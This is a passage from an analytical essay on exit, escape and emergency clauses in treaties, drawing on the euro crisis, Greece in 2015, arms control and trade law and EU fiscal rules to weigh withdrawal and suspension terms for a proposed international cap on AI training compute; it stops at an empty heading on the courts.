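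That same month the European Central Bank published a legal study by Athanassiou (2009), *Withdrawal and expulsion from the EU and EMU*, which concluded that no country could lawfully give up the euro while staying in the Union. The study, reprinted in Saylor Academy's *Leaving the Euro*, lists three reasons, taken from an earlier writer, why the founders left out an exit clause. A clause would have cast doubt on the members' commitment, it might have made departures more likely, and someone would have had to work out the procedure. That procedure includes creating a currency, returning the national central bank's capital and reserves, and settling the loans it had made for the common system.

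Athanassiou found the treaties' silence on leaving the euro unsatisfactory under either reading. If a country can leave the euro by leaving the Union, it can do so without an agreement two years after giving notice, although the treaties call adopting the euro irrevocable. If euro members may leave the Union only by agreement, they have fewer rights than members that kept their own currencies, and a cautious government has a reason to postpone joining the euro. Athanassiou recommended an express clause allowing a euro member to leave only through negotiations that include the central bank.

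Expulsion was even less likely. Removing a member would require changing the treaties, which needs every member's consent, including that of the state being removed. The Union can suspend a government's voting rights for serious and persistent breaches of its basic principles, but not for debt. Other lawyers have taken a stricter view of voluntary exit. In the *Working Paper on the legal questions of replacing or supplementing the euro* (2016), published by the IMFS, a monetary research institute in Frankfurt, Helmut Siekmann argued that leaving the euro would be unlawful even with the other members' permission.

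### The case for and against a way out of the currency

The argument for having no exit is that savers can move their money faster than governments can act. Suppose savers think there is a 10% chance that their country will leave the euro within a year, and that its new currency would then lose 40% of its value. They expect to lose 4% by leaving their savings at home, while moving them to a German bank costs almost nothing. As they move their money, the country's banks weaken and an exit becomes more likely. If savers then put the chance at 30%, the expected loss rises to 12%, and more of them move their money.

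An exit clause could start such a run by making departure look like a normal option. A notice period makes most other treaties more stable, but here it would increase the danger, because once a government gave notice, depositors would know the date by which to withdraw their money.

The opposing argument is that savers can learn from the news that a country might leave, even if the treaties don't mention exit. A sovereign government can print its own money whatever it has signed, so leaving exit out of the treaties leaves the risk in place without a plan for handling it. A country without an orderly way out also has a weak bargaining position, because its alternative to a deal is a chaotic exit.

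The losses each side would suffer from an exit can change how a debtor country and its partners divide the value of a rescue deal. Suppose the deal is worth 100 in total, and that without it the debtor would lose 40 and the partners 10 in a disorderly exit. The two sides together are then 150 better off with a deal than without one. If they split that gain equally, as Grossman and Hart assumed for firms, the debtor receives −40 + 75 = 35 and the partners receive −10 + 75 = 65. If an orderly exit procedure cut the debtor's loss from 40 to 10, the gain would be 120 and each side would receive 50.

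The partners' vulnerability matters just as much. If they would also lose 40 in a disorderly exit, each side again gets 50, even without a procedure. Greece's position changed in roughly this way between 2010 and 2015. At first a Greek collapse threatened French and German banks and might have spread to Spain and Italy. By 2015 governments and official lenders held most of the Greek debt and the permanent rescue fund existed, so the partners had much less to fear.

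### Greece in 2015

Greek voters elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras in January 2015 on a promise to end the austerity attached to the country's rescue loans. Households and companies had already begun to withdraw their deposits, which fell from about 164 billion euros in November 2014 to about 122 billion at the end of June 2015. The banks replaced the money with emergency loans from the Greek central bank, and the European Central Bank could limit those loans.

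Late on 26 June Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms. Two days later the European Central Bank refused to raise the limit on emergency loans. The government closed the banks, restricted cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day and banned most transfers abroad. On 30 June Greece missed a payment of about 1.5 billion euros to the International Monetary Fund, which no advanced economy had done before. On 5 July 61% of voters rejected the terms.

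Many people now expected Greece to leave the euro, but there was still no lawful procedure for doing so. Shortly before the decisive weekend of talks, the Centre for European Reform, a London think tank, reported that EU lawyers were working urgently to find one. It identified five possible routes, some of them "barely legal". The European Commission had a detailed plan for an exit, but kept it secret for fear that disclosure would start the panic the plan was meant to contain.

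The German finance ministry then circulated a one-page paper with two options for Greece. It could accept stricter conditions, including transferring 50 billion euros of state assets to a fund that would sell them, or take a "time-out" from the euro for at least five years, during which its creditors might reduce its debt. No treaty provided for a time-out. The finance ministers still passed the idea on to the heads of government, in square brackets to show they had not agreed on it. After a night of negotiations, Tsipras accepted conditions on 13 July that most observers thought harsher than the ones voters had rejected eight days earlier. In return, Greece was promised up to 86 billion euros in new loans. The banks reopened on 20 July, but the last restrictions on moving money lasted until 2019.

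The lack of an exit clause did not prevent a run on Greek banks, though it might have slowed one, since a clause would have given savers a reason to withdraw their money sooner. The yield on ten-year Greek bonds rose from about 6% in September 2014 to more than 15% in early July 2015. But Greece had issued most of its tradable bonds under English law, so its parliament could not have converted them into a new currency, and investors were pricing the default that would probably follow an exit. A Greek law could have converted bank deposits overnight, so the withdrawals are better evidence that people feared leaving the euro itself, rather than only a default. Portugal's bond yields stayed near 3%, which suggests that the fear did not spread, though the European Central Bank was buying Portuguese bonds by then and had promised in 2012 to do more if necessary.

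The evidence on bargaining is clearer. Greece's partners had no legal power to expel it, but they could threaten something close to expulsion because Greek banks could not stay open without the European Central Bank. With no rules on leaving, the stronger side could propose the terms. An agreed procedure would have set some limits on those terms, for example by specifying who would pay for food and medicine imports in the first months. However, no procedure would have made a new Greek currency attractive, and polls showed that a large majority of Greeks wanted to keep the euro.

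The United Kingdom gave notice under Article 50 in March 2017 and left in January 2020 after three extensions. The fixed deadline put more pressure on the British than on the 27 remaining members, because trade would have been disrupted on the day it passed. No other country has used the article, although many people had predicted that an exit clause would encourage departures.

### What happens to treaties with exit clauses

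Exits are fairly common across international law. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements, as only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member, and the oldest had lost members most often. Some withdrawals are clerical. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one. But the count omits notices that governments later took back and threats to leave, which can be enough to change a treaty.

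Helfer argues that more states will join an agreement, and accept deeper obligations, if they can easily leave when it turns out badly. After joining, though, each member has less reason to spend money on complying, because its partners may soon leave. Exit conditions that are too strict may prevent agreement altogether, or lead states to cheat when compliance becomes expensive.

A notice period eases this conflict. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that notice preserves the right to leave while protecting members from a partner's sudden departure. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, collected the notice periods of 86 agreements. According to Finke, four months falls at the 28th percentile of their sample, so well over half of the agreements require longer notice.

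Arms control treaties normally let a state leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. This condition is weak because the departing state decides for itself whether it has been met. In December 2001 the United States gave notice under such a clause that it would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited US and Russian defences against nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush cited the danger of attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended six months later, and the next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads.

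A departure can remain in dispute for decades, as North Korea's has. North Korea gave three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed to need only one more day of notice, having served the rest in 1993. Many parties did not accept this claim, and the United States still regards North Korea as violating the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, which did not end the programme. No other member has left, so the departure damaged the treaty less than many had feared.

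The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investors in energy, lets a state leave with one year's notice, but investments made before it leaves stay protected for another 20 years. Italy left in 2016. A British oil company sued it the next year over an offshore field where Italy had refused permission to drill. Arbitrators awarded the company about 190 million euros in 2022, but another panel annulled the award in 2025. This kind of clause, called a survival or sunset clause, protects people who relied on the treaty, but it can also bind a government to a policy its voters have abandoned. France and Germany left in 2023 because they thought the treaty obstructed their climate policies, but the clause still covers older investments there.

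A party can leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice, citing the threat from Russia, and by February 2026 all five had left. Ukraine could not lawfully leave because it was already at war with Russia, which had never joined the treaty. Instead, Ukraine notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Several parties objected because the treaty does not provide for suspension. Ukraine could point to the Vienna Convention, which allows suspension after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances, but the landmine treaty's rule on wartime withdrawal makes it hard to argue that the drafters had not foreseen a war.

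The landmine treaty therefore blocked withdrawal only for the state with the strongest reason to leave. Five neighbouring states left within months, which suggests that exits cluster when members face the same threat. The treaty still has about 160 parties, but an agreement between two rival AI powers would in practice end if either one left.

### Two exit designs for an AI agreement

The MIRI draft and Finke both include an exit clause for extraordinary events and disagree about nearly everything else.

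| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a two-year extension if the parties agree |
| Notice | Twelve months | Four months |
| AI chips of a state that leaves | Handed over or permanently disabled | No duty to give them up |
| Lifting the limits | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | When it meets conditions that the parties agree on during the first five years |

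The MIRI draft requires a departing state to prove, during its year of notice, that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. Under inspectors' supervision, the state must move its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the 1967 treaty on outer space requires a year, but neither makes a departing state give anything up. A state that has left would still be exposed to the same forcible measures as any other outsider.

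The terms are this strict because a state could join, build up its chip industry with the other members' help, and then leave to race ahead. The draft therefore lets the Council limit yearly chip production, and it controls sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that the draft leaves out, including switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

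Finke starts from a different problem. A cap on training is a substitute for a direct measure of danger, so the parties should raise it at some point, and they need to know when. Finke calls a rule for deciding this a relaxation condition. None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey, which include the nuclear, naval, climate and ozone agreements, states what would have to happen for its purpose to be complete and the treaty to end. Their final clauses mostly cover members that want to leave early.

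A good condition for relaxing the cap on AI training should track the danger, leave governments some control over their own affairs, be easy to check and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these qualities in that order, and no candidate has all of them. A fixed date is easy to check but unrelated to safety. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a safe period under the cap does not show that training above it would be safe. A council of experts could judge whether safety research has advanced far enough. This would track the danger best, but governments would have to accept the experts' view on questions such as whether mass unemployment matters as much as a rogue AI.

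Finke would postpone the choice. The cap applies from the first day, and a new organisation has five years to propose conditions for lifting it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke's model is the 1985 ozone convention, which left the restrictions for later, but Finke puts them first because AI is moving much faster than the ozone hole grew.

This leaves a weakness at the five-year mark. If the parties have not agreed on conditions by then, the agreement ends unless they extend it, so a government that wants to be free of the cap can refuse both the conditions and the extension. Companies that expect this would spend the last year preparing for large training runs. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of signatories decide, which reduces the problem only if the reluctant government is outside the group.

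### Why four months

Finke bases the notice period on the case in which a party would most plausibly want to leave. In that case, a non-party that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The parties should be free to respond before the centre opens. Finke assumes a high cap, about as much computation as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre of this kind allows 12 months, but developers have completed a frontier facility in about four. If a party gives notice on the day construction begins, a four-month notice period ends just as the fastest builder could finish.

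If no outsider could plausibly catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke's reasons are the disputes over North Korea and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of five powers. The naval treaty is better evidence for a minimum term than for having no exit, because it bound its members until the end of 1936 and allowed any of them to end it then with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, almost as soon as it could. Finke's agreement would expire after five years anyway, so dropping the clause would also bind members for a limited time, which is much less severe than an unlimited treaty with no way out.

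### Shock B under both designs

The example agreement's cap is far lower than the one in Finke's calculation. The thousand H100 chips that the outsider uses in shock B draw little more than a megawatt, about a thousandth of the power of the centres assumed in the four-month estimate, and would fit in an existing building. Finke warns that the estimate fails if the cap covers centres that are easier to build, as the example agreement's cap does.

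Suppose the United States gives notice on the day the outsider switches on its thousand chips. The chips perform about 10^25 operations in four months, ten times the cap, and about 3 × 10^25 in a year. Under either notice period, the outsider is well past the cap before the United States is free to respond.

Under Finke's terms, that delay would barely set the United States back in the race. With 100,000 H100s, it could match the outsider's four-month run in about 28 hours. The greater danger is that China, which would learn of the American notice at once, could give its own the same week, freeing both states from the cap at nearly the same time. A state with a thousand chips would then have prompted two states with millions to withdraw. The notice period gives American and Chinese diplomats four months to prevent this, for example by jointly pressing the outsider to join.

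Under the MIRI draft, leaving would be a pointless response to shock B, because a state without chips cannot catch up with anyone. The parties would have to stay and deal with the outsider together, first by cutting off its chip supply and imposing sanctions. This keeps the agreement intact if it works, but if it fails, the members are bound by a cap that a rival ignores, and their governments would be under great pressure to break the rules.

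The obvious objection is that no great power would accept these terms. Ten million AI chips at the 2025 price of an H100 are worth about 310 billion dollars, and the United States would have to surrender its share under the supervision of a Council that includes China. The Council also could not easily collect the chips. The European Central Bank could restrict the supply of money to Greek banks from Frankfurt, but the Council could not control a data centre in Texas remotely without the switches that the draft omits. An American government determined to leave would probably keep its chips and accept being in breach.

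Scher and colleagues have a partial answer, because the terms would bind China as well. A government that fears a rival's departure more than it values its own freedom to leave should want a strict clause. But this reasoning supports strict terms only for governments that share MIRI's view of the danger. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or manageable, would see a large, certain loss and a small, uncertain benefit. Strict exit terms would then reduce membership, as Helfer predicts.

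The example agreement could take a middle course, modelled on the Energy Charter Treaty. A state could leave after four months and keep its chips, provided that it stayed on the register and admitted inspectors for two more years. Its rivals could then see whether it was training above the cap and would not have to assume the worst. A government would find these terms easier to accept than a promise to disarm. But they would not stop a determined state from building a dangerous model, and like any duty that outlasts membership, they depend on the former member's cooperation.

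Without a clause of that kind, a state that leaves to escape the cap also loses the inspections. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw only from the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. A government that wanted only to match the outsider's training run would also give up its right to know what was happening in China's data centres.

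## Escape clauses: suspending a rule without leaving the agreement

An escape clause would let that government match the outsider without losing its inspections. Such a clause lets a party temporarily suspend one obligation while keeping its membership, its vote, and its other rights and duties.

A state that uses an escape clause breaks no rule, and the others can expect it to comply again. A state that withdraws, by contrast, gives up the whole treaty. An exemption permanently takes an activity outside the rules, so a state that relies on it never has to return to compliance. In a tolerated breach, a state breaks a rule and the others let it pass, as the EU's finance ministers did when France and Germany exceeded the deficit limit in 2003, and afterwards nobody can be sure the rule still applies.

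### Why using the clause should cost something

Nearly every trade agreement contains an escape clause, although the clause weakens the promise to keep tariffs low. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) explain why in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, using a model of two governments that promise each other low trade barriers. In any one year, each would gain by raising its own barriers while the other keeps its promise, but both lose if both raise them. The temptation varies with the pressure from domestic industries. A government knows how much pressure it faces this year, but not how much it will face in later years or how much its partner faces.

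Suppose that cooperation is worth 10 a year more to each government than a trade war, and that each values a gain 20% less for every year it has to wait. Future cooperation is then worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + ... = 40. In an ordinary year a government would gain 5 by breaking its promise, so it complies. One year in ten, a large industry is in trouble and the government would gain 60 by raising tariffs. If any breach ends the agreement for good, the government will give up a future worth 40 to gain 60 now. With both governments exposed to this risk, the agreement has only a 12% chance of lasting ten years.

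An escape clause could let a government raise tariffs for one year at a cost of 20, which it might pay by cutting tariffs on other goods. In an ordinary year, the government would not use the clause, because raising tariffs would gain it only 5. In a bad year, it gets 40 if it keeps its promise, 60 if it breaks the agreement, and 80 if it uses the clause and then returns to the agreement (60 − 20 + 40). Its partner accepts the clause because it too may need one someday.

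If the clause cost only 2, both governments would use it every year and the agreement would achieve almost nothing. If it cost 50, a government in a bad year would get 50 by using the clause and 60 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would collapse as if it had no clause. In this example any cost between 5 and 40 works, ignoring the clause's effect on the value of future cooperation.

No court has to collect the payment, because the government pays openly to keep its partner's trust. An international body only needs to confirm the payment. The clause also makes the agreement easier to reach, because governments bargain less hard over terms they can suspend in a bad year.

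The model has two limits that matter for AI. It treats the governments as identical, and Rosendorff and Milner note that a government better able to absorb shocks would want a higher cost for using the escape clause. It also assumes that the escape ends completely, with tariffs returning to their previous level a year later.

### Trade safeguards and human-rights derogations

Article XIX of the GATT lets a government raise trade barriers again when imports cause or threaten serious injury to one of its industries. Under the original rules, exporting countries could demand compensation or retaliate. Governments found this burdensome and used the article only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Rosendorff and Milner. The anti-dumping rules let them tax unfairly cheap imports without compensating anyone, and they used those rules more than two thousand times after 1970. They also pressed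 exporters to limit their own sales, as Japanese carmakers did in the United States from 1981. When governments founded the WTO, they banned such deals and ruled out retaliation during the first three years of an Article XIX barrier, hoping that governments would use the article more.

An escape clause that is hard to use can also push members out of an agreement. The Exchange Rate Mechanism, which linked European currencies before the euro, allowed members to renegotiate their rates. Governments became less willing to accept such changes as the single currency approached, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left the mechanism.

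A government that invokes an escape clause usually knows more about its own need than its partners do. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study trade agreements under this condition. If partners cannot check the need, using the clause must have a drawback that discourages false claims. The drawback need not be financial. Under WTO rules, a government that has protected a product must normally wait at least two years before protecting it again.

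The European Convention on Human Rights relies on judges instead of payments to limit suspensions. Article 15 lets a government suspend some rights, or "derogate", in a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government must tell the Council of Europe what it is doing and why, and it can never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. After the attacks of September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Britain's highest court ruled in 2004 that the detentions went too far, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009. The convention sets no time limit on derogations, and Ukraine, which first derogated in 2015, was still doing so ten years later.

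### How the EU suspended its budget rules

The EU added a general escape clause to its budget rules in 2011, after the first rescues. The clause lets all governments depart temporarily from their budget targets during a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole Union, as long as their finances remain sustainable in the medium term.

Finance ministers first used the escape clause in March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the European economy. Governments borrowed about 7% of the Union's output that year, and almost all of them exceeded the 3% limit, which would have broken the rules without the clause.

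The clause had a clear trigger but no end date. EU output had recovered to its 2019 level by the end of 2021, yet in May 2022 the Commission extended the suspension through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. The European Fiscal Board, an independent panel that advises the Commission, considered the 2020 decision justified. But it found that the decision had in effect frozen the rules and that the timetable for ending the suspension left too much room for political manoeuvring, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends streamlining use of EU fiscal rules escape clause*. The European Fiscal Board (2023) wrote in its annual report that the Commission had kept the rules suspended after the conditions for the clause no longer applied. Governments received numerical budget recommendations in July 2023 for the first time since 2019 (European Commission,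 2023), and the suspension ended that December.

New rules in 2024 gave each government its own spending path and added a national escape clause, which applies to one state at a time. A state can use it in exceptional circumstances outside its control that have a major impact on its public finances, according to the Council of the EU's *Coordinated activation of the National Escape Clause* (2025). Ministers must also set a time limit, which corrects the main fault of the general clause.

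The first use of the clause stretched its trigger. In March 2025 the Commission invited every member to activate it together to pay for defence, with the same allowance of up to 1.5% of output a year. Pench (2025) called that cap legally questionable in *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure*. Fifteen states activated the clause in July 2025 for four years (The Sofia Globe, *EU ministers activate flexibility in EU fiscal rules for Bulgaria*), and the total had reached 18 by October 2026 (Heimberger 2026, *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*). Members' needs differed widely. Between 2021 and 2024 Estonia had raised military spending from 2.0% to 3.7% of output, while Spain's and Portugal's had barely changed.

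In June 2026 the EU extended the clause to some spending that reduces dependence on imported fossil fuels. Italy applied in September (Xinhua, *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*, 2026), and ministers approved the request on 9 November (Bonini, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*, 2026).

Governments that use the clause compensate nobody, but Heimberger argues that they will have to raise taxes or cut other spending when it lapses after 2028, and that those with high debts and deficits will have to adjust most. This may explain why Italy held back at first and Portugal has used little of its allowance. The extra spending still counts towards the headline deficit, so Austria may take longer to get out of its deficit procedure. But the prospect of adjusting in 2029 restrains a government only if it believes that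 the EU will enforce the rules then.

Fiscal discipline has only partly returned, and public debt is still growing faster than output. On 24 November 2026 the Commission judged eight of 17 euro members' draft budgets for 2027 compliant and six at risk of seriously breaking the rules (EUbusiness, *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances*, 2026). It put eight of the ten open deficit procedures against EU states on hold and recommended tougher steps against Bulgaria and Hungary. It decided not to open procedures for now against Germany and Lithuania, which both use the escape clause (The Brussels Times, *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*, 2026).

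The clauses are not the only reason states risk breaking the rules. Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands are among the six states at serious risk of doing so, and none has activated the national clause. Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Slovakia have activated it and submitted compliant budgets. Still, 2024 is the only year since 2020 in which the rules have applied to every state without a suspension. The pattern fits Rosendorff and Milner's prediction about clauses that states can use with little penalty.

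### Emergency derogation and national security in AI law

The AI Act has an escape clause for products. Companies normally have to show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before anyone can sell or use it, a step called conformity assessment. *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* lets a national authority allow a specific system before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. For example, a flooded city might need a new system for sorting emergency calls. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

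Police and civil-protection authorities can start using a high-risk system in urgent cases and ask for permission afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Recital 130* page. If the national authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard its results. Other member states and the Commission can object to a permission within 15 days. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 46 unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the clause will have few duties to suspend before December 2027.

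Governments can rely on the exemptions for national security without an emergency, a notification or an end date. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence, and it does not require parties to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law.

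American steel tariffs show the difference between an escape clause with a time limit and one without. In March 2002 President Bush used the GATT safeguard clause to impose tariffs of up to 30% for three years. WTO judges ruled that the United States had not met the clause's conditions, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. In March 2018 President Trump imposed a 25% steel tariff and defended it under the GATT's national-security exception, which has no time limit. A WTO panel ruled against the tariff in 2022. The United States rejected the ruling, and in 2025 Trump doubled the rate.

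A national security exemption would make a training cap largely ineffective, because the American and Chinese governments could describe almost any frontier model as a matter of national security.

### A clause for the example agreement

The example agreement would need an escape clause mainly for shock B, in which a non-party trains at the cap and can go further. In shock A the parties need a stricter cap, and in shock C they need a fast shutdown, while an escape clause can only loosen a rule. A sixth article might contain these terms:

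- **Grounds.** A party may ask for release from article 1 if a non-party has trained a model above the cap or will soon be able to.
- **Evidence.** The technical body has 30 days to assess the evidence, such as satellite images, chip sales and tests of the outsider's model. Neither Council member can block its finding.
- **Scope.** The release covers one training run, no larger than the outsider's. Monitoring, the chip register and the ban on exports to non-parties stay in force.
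- **Cost.** The party accepts resident inspectors at all its large data centres, pays for them, and cannot use the clause again for two years.
- **Time limit.** The release lapses after six months unless the technical body renews it on new evidence.

Governments would object to the rule on evidence, since their best information may come from spies they do not want to expose. But if a government could release itself on its own word, the clause would become another national-security exemption. The 30 days would do little harm to a leading power, because its far larger stock of chips would let it match the outsider's training run soon after it was released.

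Using the clause must be less burdensome than leaving the agreement. Finke's exit terms are mild, so a government might give notice rather than accept resident inspectors. The MIRI draft's exit terms are so harsh that the conditions for using the clause could be much stricter before any government preferred to leave.

One great power's request to suspend a rule would probably prompt the other's, as with withdrawal. Rosendorff and Milner assume that each country's shocks are independent, though they expect their central result to hold without that assumption. Shock B doesn't fit the assumption, because the same outsider alarms both powers.

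### When the release cannot be undone

A tariff has little effect after a government lifts it, but a training run leaves a model behind. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes less than three hours, and the resulting model fits on an ordinary hard drive. When the suspension ends, the state complies with the cap again but still has the model. It can use the model for weapons research, or train smaller models on its answers while staying under the cap. Even if it promises to delete the model, nobody can prove that no copy survives.

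In the trade example, this means the gain of 5 from breaking the rule in an ordinary year recurs every year. With later years counting for less, the total is 5 + 4 + 3.2 and so on, which adds up to 25. A cost of 20 no longer deters a government from using the clause without real need, and the range of workable costs shrinks from 5–40 to 25–40. If the lasting gain is 8 a year, the total reaches 40 and no cost works. The cap would then hold only if sanctions, or fear of what the model might do, kept governments from breaking it.

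Irreversibility may also help explain why arms control treaties seldom have escape clauses. A state with a temporary right to test a new warhead would still have what it learned from the tests when the right expired. Rosendorff and Milner found no escape clauses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles or most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons. They suggest this is because voters and lobbies put less pressure on governments over arms than over trade.

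Article 6 therefore also needs to require the reversible steps first. For three months the party could assemble chips and prepare a data centre under inspection, but not train. If the outsider backed down, the other parties could watch it dismantle the site. It could then train a model, but only in a building where foreign inspectors had been present from the start and checked everything that left. The model would have to stay there, and the party could use it only to defend against the outsider's systems. This would make it harder to copy the model secretly, though the party's engineers would still remember what they had learned from the run. If the outsider remained a threat when the six months ended, the party would be very unlikely to give up the model.

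## Improvisation: how the euro area acted when its rules ran out

An escape clause like article 6 at least settles in advance who judges the evidence and how long a release lasts. The euro's founders wrote no such clause for a government that could no longer borrow, so from 2010 their successors improvised. Improvisation here means crisis action that no rule provides for and that leaders justify afterwards or by stretching existing rules.

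The less a careful reader could have predicted an action from the legal text, the more it counts as improvisation rather than the use of a granted power. When finance ministers suspended the EU's budget targets in March 2020, they used an escape clause that already specified who could act, under what conditions and on which targets. By contrast, nobody reading the European treaties in 2009 could have predicted a rescue company in Luxembourg or an unlimited offer to buy Spanish bonds. Many cases fall in between, because officials under pressure usually look for an existing article and read it broadly.

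### The rescue funds and the first bond purchases

The no-bail-out rule was the first obstacle to helping Greece. The other euro members reasoned that lending to a state is not the same as taking over its debts, and on 2 May 2010 they agreed to lend Greece 80 billion euros in bilateral loans. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) added 30 billion.

Investors then began selling the bonds of Portugal and Spain. Finance ministers met on Sunday 9 May and wanted an answer before the Asian markets opened. The Commission could borrow 60 billion euros against the EU budget under Article 122, which already offered a way around the no-bail-out rule. The article covers "exceptional occurrences" beyond a member's control, and ministers decided that a debt crisis qualified. To lend more, they founded a private company under Luxembourg law, the European Financial Stability Facility, which required no change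 to the EU treaties. It had share capital of 31,000 euros and government guarantees of 440 billion. But lenders trusted only the guarantees of the most creditworthy states, so it could at first lend only about 250 billion. Governments raised the guarantees to 780 billion in 2011. Slovakia's parliament rejected the increase that October, which brought down the government, and approved it two days later.

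On 10 May 2010 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying government bonds from investors, since it could not buy them from governments. It argued that panic in the bond markets was preventing its interest-rate decisions from affecting companies and households. Its holdings under this programme peaked at about 220 billion euros. Axel Weber, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, publicly objected within days and resigned the following year. The ECB described the purchases as limited and temporary, which gave investors a reason to sell while it was still buying. Italy's ten-year borrowing cost passed 7% in November 2011.

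The Luxembourg company could make new loans only until the middle of 2013. Its permanent successor, the European Stability Mechanism, can lend up to 500 billion euros. The euro members founded it through a separate treaty, outside the slow procedure for revising the EU's treaties.

### A bank supervisor and a promise

In June 2012 government leaders agreed to put a common supervisor over the euro area's banks, so that the rescue fund could lend to weak banks directly instead of adding to their governments' debts. The treaties left supervision to national authorities, but one article let ministers give the central bank "specific tasks" in supervision if they all agreed. Ministers used that article, and in November 2014 the central bank took over the supervision of about 120 banks, which held more than 80% of the euro area's bank assets.

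That was too slow for Spain, whose ten-year borrowing cost had passed 7.5% by late July 2012. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the Bank's president, told investors in London that it would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", within its mandate. On 6 September the Bank explained how it would do this, through a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions. It would buy government bonds from investors, without a limit on the amount, if the bonds had one to three years left to run and the government had accepted the rescue fund's conditions. No government ever applied, and the Bank never bought a bond under the programme.

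Suppose a government owes 1,000, has to renew all of it and can afford 50 a year in interest. If investors trust it and ask for 3%, it pays 30 and their trust is justified. If they fear a default and ask for 7%, it owes 70, which it cannot pay, so their fear is justified too. A central bank can prevent the second outcome by promising to buy the debt whenever the rate passes 4%. Investors who know they can always sell at that price have no reason to demand 7%, so the central bank has no need to buy anything. The promise would fail if the government could afford only 20, because it could not pay even 3% and the central bank would take over the investors' losses. This is why the Bank insisted on the fund's conditions.

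Yields, the annual returns investors require on bonds, fell for more than two years.

| Approximate ten-year yield | Spain | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2012 | 7.6% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 6 September 2012 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| End of 2012 | 5.3% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| End of 2013 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| End of 2014 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Some of the fall in 2014 came from lower interest rates everywhere. But until the end of 2013, German yields rose while Spanish yields fell by more than three percentage points, even though Spain's public debt was still growing. The economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found in 2013 that yields had fallen most where they had been highest, and that changes in the countries' debts did not explain the pattern. That is what one would expect if panic had caused much of the earlier rise. The plan for a common supervisor and the opening of the permanent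 fund in October 2012 probably also helped.

### Joint borrowing and the 2022 tool

In March 2020, as the pandemic hit, the Bank announced bond purchases of 750 billion euros, and it later raised the limit to 1,850 billion. Governments also wanted to support the worst-hit members with common debt, but the treaties require the EU's budget to balance and to rely on its own revenue. Governments therefore invoked Article 122 again and booked the borrowed money as income from outside the regular budget. To reassure lenders, they raised the ceiling on what the Commission may demand from members by 0.6% of national income until 2058. The Commission could then borrow the roughly 800 billion euros for the pandemic programme, a little over half of it for grants. Every member state had to approve the higher ceiling, so the first money came only in the summer of 2021, a year after leaders struck the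 deal in July 2020.

In June 2022, as the Bank prepared to raise interest rates against inflation, Italy's ten-year yield passed 4%. The 2012 programme was unattractive because a government had to request a rescue first, and no Italian government wanted to. On 21 July the Bank announced the Transmission Protection Instrument, which lets it buy the bonds of a country whose borrowing costs rise for reasons its economy does not justify, again without a fixed limit. The Bank itself judges whether the country's policies are sound, a task it had left largely to governments and the rescue fund in 2012. The Bank did not use the instrument in its first three years.

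### What the courts allowed

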